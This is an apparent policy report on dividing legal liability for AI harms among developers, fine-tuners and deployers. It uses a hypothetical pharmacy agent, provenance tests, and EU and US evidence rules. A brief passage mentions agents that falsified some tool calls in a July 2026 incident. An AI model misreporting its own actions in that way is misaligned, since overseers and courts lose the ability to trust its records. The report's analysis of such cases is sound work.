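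- **Regulate the original developers.** They could have to test likely modifications, monitor fine-tuning or leave a margin of safety. This involves fewer and richer companies, but many of the measures are impractical for published weights. Developers might also respond by forbidding modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods.
- **Add no new regulation.** Governments could clarify tort law or issue voluntary guidance. This avoids burdening harmless projects, but injured people often lack the information they need to prove carelessness.

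Williams and colleagues recommend at least voluntary guidance, along with duties on original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would impose duties on downstream companies only if evidence of harm from modified models accumulates. Even then, the rules would cover a company only if the original model was already regulated and the company either knowingly altered safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show that the risk remained acceptable.

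The fine-tuner in the pharmacy example deliberately reduced refusals, so it would probably meet the condition about safeguards, however little compute it used. But if the base model was too small to be regulated, the fine-tuner would have no duties. Williams and colleagues accept this limit because they want downstream duties to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to models they don't already cover. Their definition of a modification would be harder to apply to the pharmacy. The definition includes scaffolding, but removing a human review changes neither the model nor, perhaps, the software around it.

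A knowledge test can also reward fine-tuners for staying ignorant, since one that never runs a safety evaluation has fewer reasons to believe anything is wrong. Williams and colleagues describe their approach as relatively difficult to game, partly because it also includes more specific signs of danger, such as a warning from the original developer or a large amount of compute. None of their options determines who pays the patient, although breaking a safety duty could help prove negligence.

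### Compensation first, shares later

Joint and several liability lets a court award the patient compensation before anyone has determined how much control each company had. The patient only has to prove that a company is liable. The companies work out their shares afterwards, using records that the patient may never see.

The revised Product Liability Directive uses this approach, and several American proposals would extend it to AI supply chains. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would allow joint and several liability along the value chain of a frontier model (one of the most advanced). It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Under a similar draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, deployers that substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it would be liable as developers, and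 companies that both contributed to a harm would be jointly and severally liable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* also has separate sections on developer and deployer liability.

The rule matters most when one company cannot pay. Suppose the patient's loss is €1 million, a court adopts the Shapley shares of about 22, 42 and 37 per cent for the developer, fine-tuner and pharmacy, and the fine-tuner is insolvent. The patient collects the full amount from the developer, which recovers about €367,000 from the pharmacy and bears the remaining €633,000, nearly three times its own share. A legislature could reduce the developer's burden by dividing the insolvent company's share between the other two in proportion to their own. The developer would then bear about €371,000 and the pharmacy €629,000,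 and the patient would still receive the full amount.

Large developers can reasonably object that such a rule makes them insure everyone who builds on their models. A developer with an API can require its customers to carry insurance or refuse to serve risky ones. It cannot do either with people who download its weights anonymously, so the rule may discourage wealthy companies from publishing models. But if the loss must fall on someone other than the company that caused it, a developer can usually absorb or insure it more easily than an injured patient can.

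Exceptions can undo much of the protection that joint liability offers. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the developer in the pharmacy example would argue that the fine-tuner had substantially altered the model. The patient might then need the before-and-after evidence that joint liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The base model is also probably too small to count as a frontier model.

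A developer could also reverse the division by contract, by making its customers promise to repay whatever it owed to victims. A separate model bill on strict liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such promises when they benefit a frontier developer. It would also ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering their injury.

### The developer's liability for unintended actions

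Some recent bills in the US Congress focus on developers rather than the whole chain. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The draft SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is mainly about safety, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced it, mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but not compensation for victims.

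Liability for unintended actions suits the Hugging Face break-in well because the disputed facts would be whose model acted and whether anyone intended the action. These are much simpler to establish than percentages of control.

The liability rule is harder to apply to the pharmacy example. The model carried out the request, so the order was unintended only if a court considers what the developer or the pharmacy wanted. If the court considers what the developer wanted, the patient may have a claim even though the developer published the model's weights and had never heard of the pharmacy. The result would also depend on whether "developer" includes a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and on whether the patient must prove carelessness. Hashim and colleagues' one-sentence summary of the rule does not settle these points.

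A rule that held only the developer liable would give the pharmacy no reason to restore its review, even though that was the cheapest single precaution. Ordinary negligence claims against the pharmacy could provide that reason if the statute still allowed them. A developer might also make safe use a condition of its licence, but with published weights it would rarely discover a breach before someone was hurt.

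### Liability that rewards giving up control

The proposal closest to the idea of control over risk would make each company pay for harm from the layers it controlled. Cobbe, Veale and Singh, as summarised by Riegler and colleagues, argue that accountability should follow factual control regardless of contract terms. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats control as one of four principles for dividing regulatory duties, along with foreseeability, benefit and capability.

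A court would have to find out who could change, see or stop each layer, and when, and which layer produced the harm. In the pharmacy example, the developer would be responsible for the model's original weakness, the fine-tuner for making it worse, and the pharmacy for the ordering tool and the missing review. But 16 of the 20 harmful orders in the example needed carelessness by at least two companies, so no single layer produced them. The court would need a further rule, such as the Shapley value, to divide the fault for those orders.

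A more serious difficulty is that a company can choose to have less control. According to Teichmann, the AI Act relaxes some duties for developers that freely release their weights, because they have given up direct control over later use. The Act does not extend this relief to models with systemic risk. Some relief makes sense, but if liability for harm followed the same reasoning, a developer could reduce its liability by releasing the weights of a model it could have supervised.

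Suppose that each harmful order costs 100 euros and the developer is choosing how to release its model. If it keeps the model behind an API, it can spend 200 euros per 10,000 conversations on monitoring and block half of the 20 harmful orders. A court charges the developer a quarter of the remaining harm if it finds that the developer had control. The developer's costs depend on which moment the court considers:

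| When the court looks for control | API with monitoring | API without monitoring | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm happens | €450 | €500 | €0 |
| At any time, including before release | €450 | €500 | €500 |

Monitoring would cost 200 euros and prevent 1,000 euros of harm. Under the rule in the first row, the developer still saves 450 euros by publishing the weights, after which nobody monitors. Under the rule in the second row, the developer's cheapest choice is to keep control and monitor. This advantage is fragile, because monitoring would not be worth its cost to the developer under either rule if the developer's share fell below a fifth. The figures also leave out the developer's income and the benefits of open models.

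Downloadable models do have those benefits. Hugging Face's investigators turned to one when commercial APIs blocked their work, and Hilbert uses the incident to argue against stifling open-source innovation. Hilbert would let adequate warnings move responsibility from the developer to deployers and users. But a warning takes almost no effort to write, so a developer could use one to avoid responsibility for a risk that testing might have reduced. Riegler and colleagues offer a better basis for a limited duty. They would have developers who will lose control of a model on release test beforehand what others could get out of it. A developer would then have a good defence if it had tested carefully and published the results, but not if it had released the weights untested.

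Developers can give up control in ways other than publishing weights. Williams and colleagues point out that if rules covered only the main developer, it could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on prohibited data. A developer that offers an API can also agree not to keep customers' conversations. In each case, a court could ask what the company could do before the arrangement and whether it had a good reason for the change.

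Making liability depend on what a company knew can also discourage record-keeping, because a log full of dangerous orders may be the best evidence against the company, while a company without logs can say that it knew nothing. Zhang's record-keeping duty addresses this, but the required period has to be long enough. Teichmann notes that the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, whereas the Future of Life Institute's bill on strict liability would let a victim sue years later. A court could also assume that missing records would have hurt the case of the company that should have kept them. Joint and several liability gives companies another reason to keep records, since a developer that has paid the patient in full needs proof to recover anything from the pharmacy.

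### Comparing the proposals

Most of these rules are untested in disputes among a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer, so the entries below are predictions. Victims have to prove the most under the rules that require the closest examination of control or intent, unless those rules come with a presumption or a duty to keep records.

| Proposal | Victim's burden | Incentive to take care | Effect on open weights | Incentive to avoid control or records |
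|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent at each layer (Hilbert) | Heavy without a presumption of defect | Good where the harm is foreseeable | Mild if warnings shift responsibility | Strong for records, which can prove knowledge |
| Common fund (Hilbert) | Light | Weak unless fault claims continue | Depends on who pays the levy | Little |
| Capability reconfiguration (Zhang) | Moderate if fine-tuners keep the required records | Strong for fine-tuners | Puts more risk on companies that adapt the weights | Low for records if a regulator enforces the duty |
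| Duty to assess the harness (Riegler and colleagues) | Mostly unchanged | Strong for harness builders that comply | Requires more testing before release | Some, because developers that can observe use owe more |
| Component-law factors | Heavy, with five factors to dispute | Uneven | Protects distant suppliers | Strong, because helping a customer adds risk |
| Regulating companies that modify models | Mostly unchanged, though a breach may help | Strong for companies within the rules | Raises the cost of adapting models | Some, because a knowledge test can reward not looking |
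| Regulating original developers | Mostly unchanged, though a breach may help | Strong for developers | May discourage release | Some, through subsidiaries |
| Guidance and existing tort law | Heavy | Weak where harm is hard to trace | Least restrictive | Strong, because missing evidence helps defendants |
| Control of each layer | Heavy | Strong while a company keeps control | Favours release if courts look only at the time of harm | Strongest |
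| Joint and several liability with recourse | Light once a company's liability is clear | Weaker for companies that others end up paying for | May discourage wealthy developers from release | Low for records, which companies need for recourse |
| Developer liability for unintended actions | Light if the victim need not prove fault | Strong for developers, weak for deployers | May discourage release | Low if liability continues after release |

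## Whether technical traces can prove what the legal tests ask

Rules that tie liability to control, intent or care all require someone to prove facts about an AI system. Many of those facts leave traces in software, contracts and test results, but a trace alone is rarely enough to settle the legal question. In the pharmacy example, a configuration history can show that an employee's account deleted the pharmacist's review on 3 March. The court still has to decide whether deleting it was careless and whether the review would have saved the patient.

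| Question the law asks | Trace that bears on it | Who usually holds the trace | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made or approved the change? | Configuration history, training records, provenance test, licence terms | The company that ran the layer; licences are often public | Whether the change was substantial, and whether an open licence amounts to consent |
| Who could update the product? | Hosting arrangements, release history, administrator permissions | The developer for an API; whoever runs the copy for published weights | Whether a company can "supply" an update that nobody has to install |
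| Who had the right to direct the work? | Contracts, written instructions, support tickets, settings that show who chose the criteria | Both parties to the contract | Whether an unused right counts, and whether the customer delegated a decision or only bought a tool |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Risk assessments, safety tests, complaints, internal messages, published incidents | Mostly the developer and the fine-tuner | How broadly to define the harm, and what a reasonable company would have looked for |
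| Would care have prevented it? | Replays, experiments that change one layer, tool-call records | Split between whoever kept the model and whoever kept the harness and logs | What care was reasonable, and whether an average effect applies to one event |

Good records can almost prove who changed a setting or who could replace a model. Foreseeability and prevention are harder to prove because they depend on what a reasonable company would have expected and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The patient has almost none of the evidence on any of the five questions.

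Some documents also prove less than they seem to. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often cite an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A chart with a "head of medication safety" would not show that anyone at the pharmacy could have stopped the order on 20 March.

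### Error rates and the standard of proof

Suppose a provenance test detects 95% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The patient's expert applies it to the developer's base model and the fine-tuned model, and it reports a match. Jurors who hear the 1% figure may conclude that there is a 99% chance that the developer's model is the parent. The actual probability also depends on how many other models could have been the parent.

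If 1,000 base models are equally likely and the expert tests them all, the test will probably flag the true parent and about ten of the 999 others. The chance that any one flagged model is the parent is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Now suppose that contracts have already narrowed the field to two base models. Only one wrong candidate remains, and the chance becomes

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99, or 99%

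In an American civil case, where the patient must show that a fact is more probable than not, this match would be enough with up to 95 equally likely candidates. A court that wanted 90% certainty could accept it with no more than 11. Contracts, invoices and download records can reduce the number of candidates, so they may matter more than a more sensitive test. With 1,000 candidates, even a test that caught every true match would leave only about a 9% chance that the match was correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that chance to about 90%.

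Nikolić and colleagues adapt their provenance test for cases with many candidates. The adapted test first finds the model most similar to the suspect, then runs a single set of tests on that model, so the expert does not have to correct for testing every candidate separately. This limits false alarms but does not give the probability that the match is right.

A false-alarm rate is also an average. If the two remaining base models were trained on similar texts, the rate for that pair might be 20%, and the chance that the match is right would fall from 99% to about 83%.

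### Disclosure and presumptions in the Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. It makes this easier when the defendant holds the evidence or the technology is hard to understand.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The patient could therefore ask for a readable timeline of changes to the ordering system instead of 41 raw configuration files. Defendants can also obtain evidence from the claimant if they show that they need it.

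Article 10 sets out when a court must presume what the claimant has not fully proved. It presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation.
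- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect. In technically or scientifically complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. To show that proof is this difficult, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

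The recitals contrast "likely" with the high degree of probability that national courts often require, but give no number. In the pharmacy example, which uses invented figures, care by the fine-tuner had an 80% chance of preventing a harmful order picked at random, and care by the developer had a 45% chance. A court might consider 80% too low for the usual standard but enough to count as likely. It is much less clear whether 45% would be enough.

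The defendant can rebut every presumption. If the fine-tuner withholds its safety tests and the court presumes that its model was defective, the fine-tuner could still submit replays in which the model flagged dangerous doses as reliably as anyone could expect. Replays in which the base model performed just as badly as the fine-tuned one would be less useful against the patient, because a manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that it chose to build in. They could still help the fine-tuner recover money from the developer.

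These rules leave gaps. The presumptions cover only defects and causation, so the patient still has to prove that a company counts as a manufacturer, which may require evidence of who modified the model and whether the change was substantial. Article 9 lets the patient seek evidence only from defendants, and the recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sued only the fine-tuner could not use Article 9 to get the pharmacy's logs. The presumptions also do not apply to ordinary negligence claims. If the court regards the pharmacy as a user of the model, negligence may be the patient's only claim against it.

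### Discovery and expert evidence in the United States

Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, compares Article 9 to discovery in the United States and disclosure in the United Kingdom. American discovery goes further. In a federal case, the patient could request any unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. The patient could also question the fine-tuner's engineers under oath and subpoena a developer that is not a party to the case, neither of which Article 9 provides for.

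American courts can do less if a company never kept the evidence. The duty to preserve records normally begins when a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, so routine deletion before that point usually has no legal consequence. If a company loses electronic records after that point because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell jurors to presume the lost records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Article 10 of the Directive does not require such intent when a defendant fails to disclose evidence.

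A claimant who obtains the records usually needs an expert to interpret them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested a method and how often it gives wrong results.

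An error rate from one setting may not apply in another. One provenance test did much worse in a study with mismatched prompt formats, so its error rate could be challenged if the expert could reach the fine-tuned model only through the pharmacy's product. Rule 702 also concerns whether the expert's method and reasoning are sound, not whether the conclusion is probably true. A judge might admit the hypothetical provenance test because it rarely errs, even though a match it finds among 1,000 candidates has only a 9% chance of being right. The expert should then have to tell the jury that there were 999 other candidates.

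### The stalled rule on AI-generated evidence

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply only to output that is offered this way and would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The first version used the term "machine-generated", which most commentators found too broad, so a revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation studies, could be enough.

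Under the committee's draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps or deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually find it unreliable, unless an expert can explain its training and show a low error rate.

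In the pharmacy example, a party might use a language model to read a long log and name the faulty step. On the Who&When benchmark, the best reported method failed to name the right step at least half the time, so its output would probably not meet the draft standard. An investigator could still use it to choose which steps to replay.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and its parent body, the Standing Committee, also declined to act in June, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. An October symposium was to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports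 that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the wider project.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is also holding in reserve a working draft on fabricated evidence. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than most exhibits must meet. The committee had deepfakes in mind, but the draft's definition includes synthetic text, so it could apply to logs like those from OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents had falsified some tool calls.

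### How long companies keep logs

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and deployers will have a similar duty (European Commission, *Article 26*). The European Union has postponed these rules until at least December 2027.

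The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the three years a victim has to sue under the Product Liability Directive, which run from when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the pharmacy's agent placed the order on 20 March and only the minimum applied to a log from that day, the pharmacy could delete it on 20 September. The patient's lawyer might not learn that a fine-tuner was involved until the following year.

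The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. If an outside vendor runs the harness, the vendor may hold the logs instead of the pharmacy. A developer that published its weights will normally have no logs of the pharmacy's use. An event log may also omit who deleted the review, the most useful fact in the pharmacy example.

Article 26 helps somewhat, because it requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents immediately to the provider and then to the authorities. Those reports would give both recipients a dated record that the deployer could not later delete.

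### Privacy, trade secrets and self-incriminating records

EU data-protection law limits how long the pharmacy can keep its logs, which contain patients' names, medicines and perhaps diagnoses, because it requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. That law overrides the AI Act's retention rules where the two conflict, and the Product Liability Directive does not affect it either. A sensible compromise would be to keep the history of prompts, permissions and approval rules for ten years, since it contains very little about patients, and to delete most conversations much earlier. The pharmacy would need to preserve the conversations connected to a reported injury.

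Trade secrets are a bigger problem for the developer and the fine-tuner, because their weights, training examples and safety tests may be their most valuable property. Article 9 of the Directive lets courts protect such material, and the recitals mention redacted documents and hearings open to only a few people. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) argue that this is not enough in Germany without in-camera proceedings, in which a court can examine secret evidence without showing it to the other side. Such proceedings would protect companies, but the patient could not properly challenge a safety test that only the judge had seen. A neutral expert could instead run agreed tests on the developer's machines and give both sides the results without copying the weights.

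A company may hold the records that would show it was at fault. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* could recover the missing data from the car, but people harmed by an online AI service usually have no physical device to examine. Article 10's presumption of a defect discourages companies from hiding evidence, but it is less effective against a company that never created any. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the requirement to compile documents does not oblige a company to invent missing data. Keeping no records does not by itself trigger a presumption unless the law required the product to be able to log its operation.

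### Whether better tracing should come first

One view is that lawmakers should improve tracing before they make it easier to win compensation. A presumption can make a careful developer pay for someone else's mistake, and the right to rebut it may not help the developer much if the pharmacy holds the only useful logs. Insurers also need to know which companies cause losses before they can charge careless ones more. In a related complaint about the German bill, DIHK argues that incomplete rules on the burden of proof, together with collective lawsuits and outside funding for them, would put Germany at a disadvantage as a place to do business.

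The opposing view is that injured people should not have to wait for forensic methods that may never become precise. If the patient can establish that the companies are liable manufacturers, presumptions and joint and several liability can provide full compensation without calculating whether the fine-tuner contributed 35% or 45%. Companies can still use detailed tracing to rebut a presumption or to divide the cost among themselves later.

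The second view is more convincing for personal injuries covered by the Directive. A patient who can show a plausible claim and a likely defect has done about as much as an outsider can. The argument is weaker for harms outside the Directive, such as defamation or a business's lost data, where claimants may need the traces to win. Patients also still need basic records of which companies supplied the model, because otherwise they would not know whom to sue.

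Recourse between the companies may be harder than the patient's own claim. Article 14 leaves it to national law, and the disclosure rules and presumptions in Articles 9 and 10 are for people claiming compensation for damage from a defective product. An insurer that takes over the patient's claim can use them, but a developer seeking a contribution from the fine-tuner may not be able to. Gibson Dunn advises companies to settle recourse and information-sharing by contract. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act will require suppliers and providers to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the European Union has added fines for those who do not. That duty also covers general-purpose models released under open licences, although it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

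Even with full access, detailed tracing may not be worth its price. Suppose the patient's loss is €1 million and the developer expects to bear 22% of it. An experiment with tens of thousands of conversations for each version of the model might persuade a court to reduce that share to 15%, which would save the developer €70,000. If the experiment and the experts cost €100,000, the developer should accept the 22%. If the same model had injured 20 patients with similar losses, the same reduction would save €1.4 million, far more than the experiment and the experts cost.
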